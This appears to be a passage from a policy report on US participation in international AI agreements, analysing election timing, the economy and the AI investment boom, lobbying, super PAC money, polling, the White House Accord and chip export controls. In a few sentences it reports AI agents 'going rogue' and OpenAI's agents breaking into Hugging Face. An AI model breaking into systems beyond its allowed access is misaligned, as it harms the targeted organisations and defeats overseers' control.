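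An approaching vote can also improve the terms a government gets. Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of National Elections*, studied loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which often require unpopular reforms. The IMF set less stringent labour conditions in loans negotiated within six months before a democratic election, and the conditions were stricter the further away the election was. In Putnam's terms, voters' anger shrinks the borrower's win-set, so the lender accepts weaker conditions. Kleine and Minaudier note that the IMF study found no sign that governments timed their loan requests to exploit this.

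An upcoming election could also help an American president bargain, even though US election dates are fixed. A partner who wanted a deal in September of an election year might drop a clause that would anger voters. But the IMF's borrowers were negotiating binding conditions that would quickly hurt their citizens. A president negotiating a nonbinding AI declaration would have a much weaker case for concessions based on voter opposition.

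### When foreign governments gain by waiting

Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, model a foreign government that can offer a deal before another country's election or wait until afterwards. The terms of the deal, x, run from 0, where the leader concedes nothing, to 1, where he concedes everything. A leader's satisfaction with a deal is

U = θ − x²

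where θ is how much he values having a deal at all. With no deal, his satisfaction is zero. For the foreign government, a deal is worth 1 − (1 − x)², and having no deal is worth −1.

In a numerical example, the foreign government can ask for concessions of 1/3 or 2/3. A dovish leader, with θ = 1/2, would accept 2/3, because 1/2 − 4/9 is slightly above zero. A hawkish leader, with θ = 1/4, would accept only 1/3.

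Suppose a hawk is in office, a dove has an even chance of replacing him, and the talks do not affect the vote. If the foreign government settles for 1/3, the deal survives the election and gives it 5/9 in each period. If it waits, it gets −1 before the election and an average of 13/18 afterward, since it can ask a dove for 2/3. By waiting, it gives up 14/9 before the election to gain an average of 1/6 afterward. Waiting is better only if the period after the election counts for more than nine times as much as the period before it. If the new president serves 48 months, that would be true only in about the last five months before he takes office.

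The five-month figure is based on invented values, but the example shows why waiting should be rare. A government that waits gives up the benefits of a deal in the meantime and may face the same kind of leader afterwards. Waiting makes even less sense before a midterm election, because the president stays in office. It could help then only if the agreement needed approval from Congress.

The model also shows that a deal is weak if a dove signs it late in his term. A hawk who inherits concessions of 2/3 would rather have no deal, so he can credibly threaten to leave and demand better terms. Melnick and Smith's example is the Iran nuclear deal, which Obama concluded in 2015 and Trump withdrew from in 2018 after campaigning against it.

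For AI agreements, the incentive to wait would be strongest in the second half of 2028. A government that wanted more than Trump would concede, such as a role for the UN, might then hold out for his successor.

### AI decisions and the calendar

Six of the twenty American decisions on multilateral AI documents between May 2019 and June 2026 came in the six months before a federal election. The United States accepted the document each time, including three times in September 2024, shortly before a close presidential election. This counts against the idea that leaders avoid AI commitments before a vote, at least when the commitment imposes little burden.

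The lack of refusals among the six election-period decisions is not evidence that elections make the United States more cooperative. If the three refusals had been distributed at random among the twenty decisions, there would have been about a 32 percent chance that none fell among those six. Biden also made five of the six decisions, and he never refused an AI document.

Six events near recent elections allow a closer test. They include one domestic agreement, the White House Accord with AI companies.

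| Event | Distance from an election | Mechanism that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Signature of the Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Two months before | None clearly |
| Launch of the safety-institute network, November 2024 | Two weeks after | Outgoing president in a hurry, weakly |
| Refusal in Paris, February 2025 | Three months after | None |
| Signature in New Delhi, February 2026 | Eight months before | None |
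| White House Accord, September 2026 | Five weeks before | Visible deal before a vote |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Twelve days after | Costly commitment put off, weakly |

The election does not seem to explain why the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention when it did. The administration signed on the day the convention opened for signature, a date it did not choose, although it could have signed later. The convention played little part in the campaign, so signing it gave the administration little to show voters. Biden also did not send it to the Senate before leaving office, as a president in a hurry to finish would have.

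The safety-institute meeting is weak evidence of an outgoing president hurrying. It took place after Trump's victory and two months before Biden left office, but the Commerce and State departments had announced it in September, before the election. Biden's diffusion rule on chip exports, issued in his last days in office, is a better example, but it was a domestic regulation.

The meeting is also evidence against the theory that foreign partners wait when a new president is about to take office. Eight other countries and the European Union took part in the network even though they knew the incoming president had different views. Membership was not binding and required little of them, so they had no reason to wait for better terms.

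The Paris refusal followed from who won the election, not from its timing. None of the four mechanisms explains why a president would refuse a free, nonbinding statement three weeks after taking office, with the next election 21 months away. Cazals and Sauquet's finding that new governments start slowly comes closest, but American negotiators objected to the statement's content rather than just asking for more time.

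The signature in New Delhi also fits none of the mechanisms. The midterms were more than eight months away both then and nine days earlier, when the United States voted against the UN's AI panel.

The White House Accord is the best example of a publicised deal before an election. Trump announced the voluntary agreement with leading AI companies on 29 September 2026. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported his statement that the companies would do more for communities that opposed data centres, by funding schools or taking steps to cut energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular". On the same day he promised never to "stifle" the technology, so he could show voters some action on AI without accepting new limits on it.

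Events in the industry explain the accord's September date at least as well as the November election does. Several AI agents had gone rogue, and executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown that month. AP reported that OpenAI had halted the release of a new model the day before the meeting. The accord was an agreement with companies, so it is weak evidence of when Trump would sign one with other governments.

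The San Francisco Declaration, part of the diplomacy on chips and computing power, came twelve days after the midterms. The administration may have held it back until after the vote, but ordinary scheduling is at least as likely an explanation. Governments seldom negotiate a text from scratch in twelve days, so some of the work probably preceded the election. But the administration had launched its AI opportunity statement in June, less than five months before the same election. In the environmental data, ratification also does not increase during the first six months after an election.

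### The reasons officials gave

No American official or foreign negotiator appears to have publicly cited the election calendar as a reason for any of the six events. In Paris, Vance criticised European regulation. Trump presented the White House Accord as self-policing by the companies and spoke of keeping America's lead.

This silence is weak evidence, because politicians have good reason to deny thinking about votes. Conconi and colleagues recall that Barack Obama attacked NAFTA during his 2008 campaign and later admitted that his rhetoric had been "overheated and amplified". Journalists sometimes find the connection. Before Germany's 2013 election, *Der Spiegel* reported a "systematic slowdown" in EU negotiations, and Kleine and Minaudier note that Ireland, then chairing the Council of Ministers, had postponed talks on car emissions until after the vote. Comparable evidence on AI would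 be a record of a government moving a summit, or holding back a finished text, because of an American election.

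## Economic conditions

Voters tend to hold the president responsible for the economy, which can change a great deal between elections. Economic conditions might therefore affect whether the United States joins AI agreements, but it is theoretically unclear whether a weak economy would make joining more or less likely.

A weak economy could make the United States either less or more willing to accept limits on AI. Leaders may avoid any agreement that looks expensive. But workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may want the government to slow it down, and an international limit would do that without letting foreign companies take over the market.

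When an economic boom depends on AI investment, limits on AI become harder to accept because they would immediately reduce growth. The boom also makes an agreement on compute more attractive, since companies need chips to fill data centres. If the boom drives American choices, the United States would probably refuse limits and join agreements that secure supplies.

### Trade agreements in hard times

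The fullest evidence on international agreements and the business cycle comes from trade. In *The Domestic Politics of Preferential Trade Agreements in Hard Times*, Mansfield and Milner (2018) found that democracies are more likely to sign trade agreements when their economies are weak. The traditional view is that downturns instead lead governments to raise trade barriers, because struggling industries demand protection.

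One possible explanation is that trade agreements help leaders avoid blame for economic slumps. Voters struggle to tell whether a slump came from a global shock or from a government that sheltered favoured industries. A trade agreement makes it harder for a leader to grant such favours, and the other members will complain publicly if he does, so signing one helps persuade voters that he did not cause the slump. Autocrats have less reason to offer this reassurance because voters cannot easily remove them.

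Mansfield and Milner examined pairs of countries in each year from 1962 to 2011, more than a million observations in all. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event, here that one country signs an agreement with another. In their main model, the terms for democracy and growth are

log-odds of signing = … + 0.627 D − 0.021 G − 0.015 (D × G)

where G is the previous year's growth in percent, and D is 1 for a full democracy and 0 for any other country. For a democracy, each extra point of growth lowers the log-odds by 0.036, which cuts the odds by about 3.5 percent. If growth drops from 4 percent, the average in the data, to minus 3 percent, the odds of signing rise by about 29 percent in a democracy and 16 percent elsewhere. A second version of the model compares recessions, meaning years when output fell by at least 2 percent, with all other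 years. In that version a recession raises a democracy's odds of signing by about 60 percent.

This is an average over many countries, and the United States is unusual. Countries with few veto players (institutions that can block a policy) were about 75 percent more likely to sign than countries with many, and the United States has many. American support for trade also fell as the economy weakened. In Pew surveys that Mansfield and Milner cite, the share of Americans who thought trade was good for the country fell from 78 percent in 2002 to 53 percent in 2008, during the financial crisis, then recovered to 68 percent by 2014. A president who signed a trade agreement in 2008 would have reassured fewer people than the theory assumes.

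An AI declaration would reassure voters even less. It has no procedure for exposing a government that breaks it, and few people would blame a slump on the lack of a declaration. The theory fits a compute accord better, at least if the accord lowers tariffs or opens markets.

### Unemployment and environmental concern

A limit on AI development resembles an environmental rule more than a trade agreement, because companies would pay for it immediately and the public would benefit later, if at all. According to *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a research review, concern about environmental problems has tended to fall when unemployment rises, over more than four decades and several recessions.

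Economic hardship itself may not change people's minds. Researchers surveyed the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011 and compared changes in their answers with changes in their finances and local economic conditions. They found little sign that people who had fared worse became less likely to believe in climate change or want action on it. Belief seemed to decline in response to political cues instead. If opinion on AI works the same way, a recession would affect it less than what party leaders said about AI at the time.

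A British survey experiment prompted people with a poor or indifferent view of the economy to think about it. They became less keen on urgent action against climate change, but remained as likely to believe that humans cause it. The drop in support for action is the more relevant result for an AI agreement, which needs support for a particular measure as well as agreement that AI is dangerous.

These studies suggest that a recession would somewhat weaken support for costly limits on AI. They provide little evidence about a recession that voters blamed on AI, since few people blame recessions on pollution.

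### American treaties and the business cycle

Few studies have tested whether economic conditions affect the international agreements the United States makes. One statistical analysis of the years 1953 to 1998 found that the United States entered into more treaties and executive agreements when inflation was higher. It also found fewer new agreements in a president's first year and under divided government. The second finding lends some support to Milner's argument that divided government hinders cooperation.

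The inflation result has no obvious explanation and may reflect other features of the period. Kelley and Pevehouse show that the United States signed multilateral treaties in bursts in the early 1970s, when inflation was fairly high, and in the 1990s, when it was low. Their models of treaty delay do not include growth, unemployment or inflation. No study appears to have tested whether a recession changes how quickly presidents send treaties to the Senate or senators approve them.

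Their results do point to an indirect effect, because popular presidents take longer to send treaties to the Senate and a poor economy usually makes presidents less popular. By their coefficient, a president whose rating is ten points lower sends a treaty about 8 percent sooner. On an average wait of 1.8 years, that is less than two months.

### The AI boom

The American economy is growing fast, and AI is one of the main reasons. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth from July to September at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. The government raised that estimate to 4.3 percent in November, partly because companies had invested more in AI and software than it first estimated (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

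Detailed figures from the first estimate give some idea of AI's contribution to growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, with investment in computers and related equipment growing at 37.4 percent and software at 9.6 percent. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own growth rate. If computer equipment and software each make up 2 percent of the economy, which is close to their weight in 2025, together they would have added about 0.9 percentage points, or a little over a quarter of the 3.4 percent growth.

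Some of that equipment came from abroad, and imports do not count towards American output. If imports made up half the growth in equipment, the contribution falls to just under 0.6 points, or about a sixth of growth. The estimate also excludes data-centre buildings and spending by households whose shares have risen, and it includes software unrelated to AI. AI therefore contributes a lot to current growth but does not account for all of it. Consumer spending rose at a 3.8 percent rate in the same quarter, and Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, told Bloomberg that the AI buildout was "not the only thing driving economic growth".

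A limit on AI would not remove this whole amount from the economy, because AI competes with other industries for workers and money. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), a wire report, attributes a fall in housing investment in six of the last seven quarters to high mortgage rates. The National Memo's commentary *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* adds that businesses in some parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Slower AI investment would free some construction workers. But the companies that lost business would feel it immediately, while home builders would take longer to notice their gains, so a president would still have reason to see a limit as expensive.

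The labour market gives voters less reason to demand protection from AI than they would have in a recession. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Some groups, such as young people trying to enter occupations in which AI already does much of the work, can struggle even when national unemployment is low. Their difficulties could create demand for limits on AI well before they showed in the national figures.

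Prices are currently the larger grievance. Inflation was 3.8 percent in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and 3.3 percent without food and energy. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported after the November elections that consumer prices had been rising faster than pay for six months, mainly after the war with Iran drove up energy costs. Voters in some states were also angry about data centres. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat elected governor of Texas, had called for a pause on new ones until the state adopted stronger rules. If voters come to blame AI for their bills, an AI boom could increase both public support for limits and their economic cost.

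### The economy at each AI decision

Unemployment has changed little while the United States has made most of its decisions on AI. It was 3.7 percent in November 2023, when the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, and 4.5 percent in November 2025, a month before Trump officials launched Pax Silica. By comparison, unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and almost 15 percent in 2020.

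The closest comparison is between September 2024, when the United States signed the Council of Europe convention, and February 2025, when it refused to sign the Paris statement. The president changed between the two decisions, but unemployment was about 4.1 percent in both months.

Growth has varied more. The table gives the annual rate for the quarter of each decision, using the revised figures that Brown reports.

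| Quarter | Growth | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 0.1% | Refused the Paris statement |
| April to June 2025 | 4.0% | Joined the G7 statement on AI for prosperity |
| October to December 2025 | 0.2% | Launched Pax Silica |
| April to June 2026 | 2.2% | Launched the AI opportunity statement |
| July to September 2026 | 4.3% | Attended the UN dialogue in Geneva at working level |

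In the two quarters with almost no growth, the United States refused one agreement and founded another, so a weak economy explains neither decision. It might still have affected what kind of agreement Washington wanted, because a chip accord promises investment and the Paris statement did not. But Trump officials also launched the AI opportunity statement, which had similar aims to the chip accord, when growth was ten times faster.

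Officials could not have known these figures when they decided. The government publishes its first estimate about a month after a quarter ends, so the near-zero growth of early 2025 became public more than two months after the Paris summit. That estimate can also be wrong by almost a percentage point, as the revision for the third quarter of 2026 showed.

The changes in growth are also small by the standards of the trade research. American output has not fallen by 2 percent in any year since 2023, so the United States has not had a recession by Mansfield and Milner's definition. Their other measure, annual growth, varies less than the quarterly rates in the table. Based on their coefficient, a difference of two percentage points in annual growth would change the odds of signing a trade agreement by about 7 percent, which is far too little to detect in twenty decisions.

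The prediction about the AI boom fits the record better, since the second Trump administration has founded accords on chips and AI exports while rejecting anything that resembles global regulation. But Trump's stated policy predicts the same choices, so the two explanations are hard to separate. In September 2026, during the fastest quarter of growth in the table, Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies and reached the narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. This counts against the boom as the main cause, but neither agreement was much of a threat to investment, so a boom may rule out only agreements that threaten it.

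### The economic case for refusing the Paris statement

JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit was largely an economic argument. He said that AI could bring an industrial revolution as important as the steam engine, but that it would "never come to pass" if regulation discouraged people from taking risks (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). His claim was about growth over decades, and he did not argue that the economy of early 2025 was too weak to bear the cost of the summit statement.

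Vance also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. That complaint concerned the companies' current business, but they would have had the same dispute with European regulators whether the economy was strong or weak.

The only economic shock close to the summit came two weeks earlier, when a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sent Nvidia's shares down by raising doubts about how many American chips the industry would need. The shock may have strengthened the administration's belief that it was in a race with China, though its officials already held that view. They stated it more fully after Paris, in the AI Action Plan and in the speech against the UN panel.

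An administration that reasons this way will resist limits on AI whether unemployment is 4 percent or 8 percent. A collapse in AI investment would test the boom's influence on policy better than any event since 2023. Limits would then slow growth less, and voters might be angry with the industry, but officials who still believed in a race with China would have a new reason to protect American companies.

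## Companies, campaign money and public opinion

The companies that American officials want to protect also try to influence those officials, as do people who fear or dislike AI. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few large interests usually beat many small ones in contests for political influence.

Suppose an international agreement would cost each of five companies $1 billion and bring $50 in benefits to each of 260 million American adults, or $13 billion in all. A $10 million lobbying campaign that cuts the agreement's chances by five percentage points is worth $50 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for it alone. An equally effective campaign for the agreement is worth $2.50 to each adult. Few people would give up an evening for that, especially since they would get the same benefit if others did the work.

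News organisations rarely cover the approval of treaties, and Kelley and Pevehouse point out that voters may never credit the senators who worked for one. Opponents need fewer votes than supporters, since 34 senators can defeat a treaty. In 1995, when Bill Clinton wanted to send the Senate the Convention on the Rights of the Child, Jesse Helms and 26 cosponsors introduced a resolution urging him not to. They were seven short of 34, but neither Clinton nor any later president has sent the convention to the Senate.

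Helms was not defending an industry, so strong conviction can have the same effect as money. Companies can also favour an agreement that binds their competitors too, as chemical makers eventually did with the ozone treaty. Olson's argument therefore cannot predict which side AI companies will take.

### What the companies want

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their rules on the most dangerous uses of AI, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. For the United States, he wanted mandatory testing of advanced models by outsiders, and he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

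After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible" and find some way to verify compliance.

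OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* nine days later, on 21 September. The company wanted the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards, including standards for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI suggested building on existing networks that include India, Japan, Britain and South Korea. The standards would cover how to measure capabilities and when to report incidents.

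| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which governments? | Democracies first, then authoritarian governments if possible | Countries in existing networks, led by the United States |
| How binding? | Mandatory testing, with a power to block models | Technical standards that would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews |
| How fast should AI advance? | Agreed limits on the rate of progress | No fixed speed, but safety research must stay ahead of capabilities |

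The two plans would face very different obstacles in Washington. A president could adopt most of OpenAI's plan by signing a nonbinding instrument and telling the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to take part. Amodei's plan would need legislation for the testing and probably for the limits on progress. In November, Amodei discussed the principles he wanted in American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz lists five of them in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026): risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

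Other company leaders have said less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei on pacing and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought the direction was right but wanted the details worked out.

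Meta has been the most openly hostile to foreign rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly attacked American controls on chip exports. The controls have reduced Nvidia's sales, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to tighten them.

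### Why a company would ask for limits

Anthropic and OpenAI have supported a slowdown even though they are among the companies that would lose the most from one. One explanation is that each would gain from slowing down only if its competitors slowed too. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let companies do more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies may be unable to arrange this themselves, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A government could give them legal protection to coordinate and impose the same limits on any company that refused to join. An agreement with China would restrain competitors there that American law cannot reach.

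A less flattering explanation is that limits favour whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but not that the industry should police itself. His objection applies most to rules that companies write for themselves, and less to Amodei's June proposal, which would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

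The Trump administration rejected the slowdown the companies had sought because it thought a pause would help China catch up, according to The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). Trump said the country already had guardrails. Two days after OpenAI published its plan, Kratsios warned the Security Council against global governance.

Companies that wanted lighter rules had done better in June. Trump postponed an executive order on early government access to new models, then signed a version that cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. Politico called the change the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The June order and the September refusal are consistent with companies succeeding when they ask for what the president already wants, but neither is good evidence that they can change his mind.

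### Lobbying and election money

Companies spend far less on lobbying than on AI itself. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported about $26 million in lobbying spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, and Meta lobbies on many besides AI, such as privacy and children's online safety.

Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million that year. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group wants one light national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

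Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). AI executives and investors were among the super PAC's largest individual donors that year.

Donations to a president's allies may affect international agreements more than spending on congressional races does, because the president alone decides whether to sign a declaration or send a treaty to the Senate. A company that wanted to prevent joint enforcement would need support in Congress only if a president had already agreed to it. But Trump opposed global governance before these donations could have persuaded him, and his administration rejected the slowdown that OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed. The donations may have bought access, but there is no sign that they changed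 his position on any international agreement.

Several of the largest donors did poorly in the midterms. Republicans had far more money than Democrats, including funds from Trump's super PAC and from Musk, who spent heavily in Texas to support Ken Paxton for the Senate. Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico. Mint also reported that candidates backed by influential corporate interests lost.

These results are a poor measure of what AI money achieved. Musk supports Republicans for many reasons, and Leading the Future set up separate arms to help Democrats and Republicans. An industry that gives to both parties can do well whichever one wins. Both AI groups were also fighting mainly over domestic law, so even a full list of their wins and losses would be weak evidence of how Congress would treat an international agreement.

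### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term federal agencies now use for all AI. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported.

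The one-page document describes four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced on 3 December for putting the layers in place.

| Layer | What each company does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
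| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hires one to assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Has independent directors oversee the process and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Each company chooses its own auditors, who report to a committee of its board. The accord specifies no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law. Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White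 House luncheon*, but he named no members.

An administration that dislikes international rules can use such an accord as a substitute for them. The six signatories include most of the American companies building the most advanced models, so Trump can say the problem is under control without giving any foreign government a role.

Voluntary commitments by companies have led to international ones before. In July 2023 seven American companies made safety promises to the Biden White House, which presented them as a complement to the G7's Hiroshima process. That October the G7 adopted a code of conduct for companies with many similar provisions. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed another set of safety commitments.

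Biden's officials worked for that result, whereas Trump's officials consistently argue against global governance. The 2026 accord would also be harder to extend abroad. Foreign governments have no right to see the audits, and without a common testing method they could not compare companies' results. OpenAI's proposal for shared measurements would address the testing problem. A later president who wanted an agreement could start with companies that already had auditors and control teams, provided they had kept their promises.

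### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September 2026, 55 percent of respondents said that slowing AI development would be good, and 73 percent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. In an AP-NORC poll published in early October, 64 percent of those who answered said the speed of AI development was "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

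According to *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, at least half of each party's supporters and of each age group in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast. This is more striking because Trump had already opposed a slowdown. In September, ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* described him as calling the campaign for one a conspiracy. In the American research on climate change, people's beliefs seemed to follow cues from party leaders. Republican voters had not followed Trump's cue by October, though they had had only a few weeks to do so.

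Voters can support slowing AI without supporting an international agreement. Someone who wants fewer data centres or worries about losing a job can favour a slowdown without having thought about China. The LessWrong post's main argument is that a slowdown by one country would fail because its competitors would carry on, so some kind of agreement is necessary. Some voters who accepted that argument might support an agreement, while others might conclude that the United States should not slow down. A poll that asked whether America should slow AI even if China did not would probably find fewer than 55 percent in favour, and a poll on allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres might find fewer still.

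### Popular support and the Senate

Majority support is also a weak predictor of what the United States will ratify. In surveys by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs between 2002 and 2012, roughly 70 percent of Americans thought their country should take part in the International Criminal Court, but no president sent the court's treaty to the Senate. In June 2002 the Senate voted 75 to 19 to restrict American cooperation with the court, and the measure became law that August.

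The International Criminal Court had broad support among people who seldom thought about it, while its opponents cared a great deal. They included the Defense Department and senators who feared that foreign prosecutors would charge American soldiers. A senator who voted against the court risked losing few votes, while one who supported it could expect an election opponent to accuse him of putting troops in danger. Support among senators may not be enough either. Kelley and Pevehouse note that the Law of the Sea Convention has at times had the support of more than two-thirds of senators and still not come to a vote.

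An AI agreement could go the same way, especially one with joint enforcement, because opponents could describe foreign inspectors much as they described foreign prosecutors. The main difference is that many Americans use AI at work or live near a proposed data centre, while few ever encountered the criminal court in daily life. Public concern has already had some effect. Reuters described the September accord as a response to mounting pressure over AI's risks, although the companies were also asking for action. That pressure led to a voluntary domestic document, which is the easiest response for a president to make.

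### Data centres and the midterms

Companies usually have a more concentrated interest in policy than the public does, but data centres reverse this. The benefits of a new one are spread across users and shareholders, while its neighbours bear the noise and building work and fear higher electricity bills. A few hundred residents who attend the same council meeting can organise more easily than an AI company's customers. Opposition has spread across the country, and by September it was a recognised danger to Republicans in the midterms.

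Some evidence suggests that anger over data centres lost Republicans votes, but it is weak. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown after struggling to overcome voters' anger over data centres, according to Mint. Mint also blames an advertisement by the Republican candidate for governor, and Brown was a former senator whom Ohio voters knew well. Democrats also won Senate seats in Republican strongholds such as Kansas and South Carolina, in an election dominated by the cost of living and the war with Iran, so they might have won Ohio even if data centres had not been an issue. A better test would compare changes in the Republican vote between counties with proposed data centres and similar counties in the same state without them.

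Voters who were already angry about prices could blame data centres, which they can see, for part of the increase in their electricity bills. Amodei promised that Anthropic would cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centres. But he thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI, and if he is right, covering the increases will not end it.

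The writer Jasmine Sun argued on ChinaTalk that after the Hugging Face break-in, anger over data centres had merged with fear of misaligned AI. She said many on the left had for years distrusted AI safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. By September, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson were both paying attention to the dangers of AI. Such a broad coalition could make it easier to find 67 senators for a treaty limiting AI, since it would include voters Republicans need.

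But its members want different things. People who oppose a local data centre can win by stopping it, and a treaty gives them nothing more. If the company builds in another state or country instead, the neighbours are satisfied and AI advances as fast as before. Local victories could strengthen the case for agreements with countries willing to host data centres, because American companies would still need the computing power. Advocates of an international limit therefore have to persuade these voters that the speed of AI development matters as well as the location of data centres. In the AP-NORC poll, almost two-thirds of Americans thought that development was too fast, but the polls do not measure how many would base their vote on it.

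## Agreements on chips and computing power

Large AI data centres need advanced chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The Trump administration has founded Pax Silica to secure the supply of these chips, made deals to sell them, and written binding rules on who may use them.

Four conditions could explain why the Trump administration is more willing to make agreements on chips than in broader AI forums. The United States controls important steps in the supply chain and can choose its partners. Existing law lets the president regulate exports without a Senate vote, and both parties want to compete with China. Biden had the same advantages but also signed the broad declarations, so they may do more to explain why presidents like agreements on computing power than why Trump refuses other agreements.

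### Chokepoints and the 2023 understandings

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies in a few countries. Nvidia and other American firms design them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and Japanese firms supply other essential equipment. Steps like these, where buyers have almost no other supplier, are called chokepoints.

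In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. American toolmakers lost business, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could go on selling. American officials therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding but never published its text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's immersion deep ultraviolet machines, an older generation that can still make fairly advanced chips.

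The three countries already belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates such controls, but it has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus. A private understanding among the three governments avoided a Russian veto and let Japan and the Netherlands act under their own laws, issue their own licences and avoid naming China.

### How American rules reach foreign products

The United States can put pressure on such partners because its export rules cover many goods made abroad. Under one rule, a foreign product normally falls under American control if more than 25 percent of its value comes from controlled American content. The threshold is 10 percent for a few destinations and zero for some chip equipment.

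Suppose a European company sells a $10 million machine containing $600,000 of controlled American parts. The American share is 6 percent, so the company normally needs no American licence. When the threshold for American content is zero, the same sale requires a licence.

The foreign direct product rule goes further because it covers certain goods made with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Since almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, American officials can regulate chips that never enter the United States. They used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying it.

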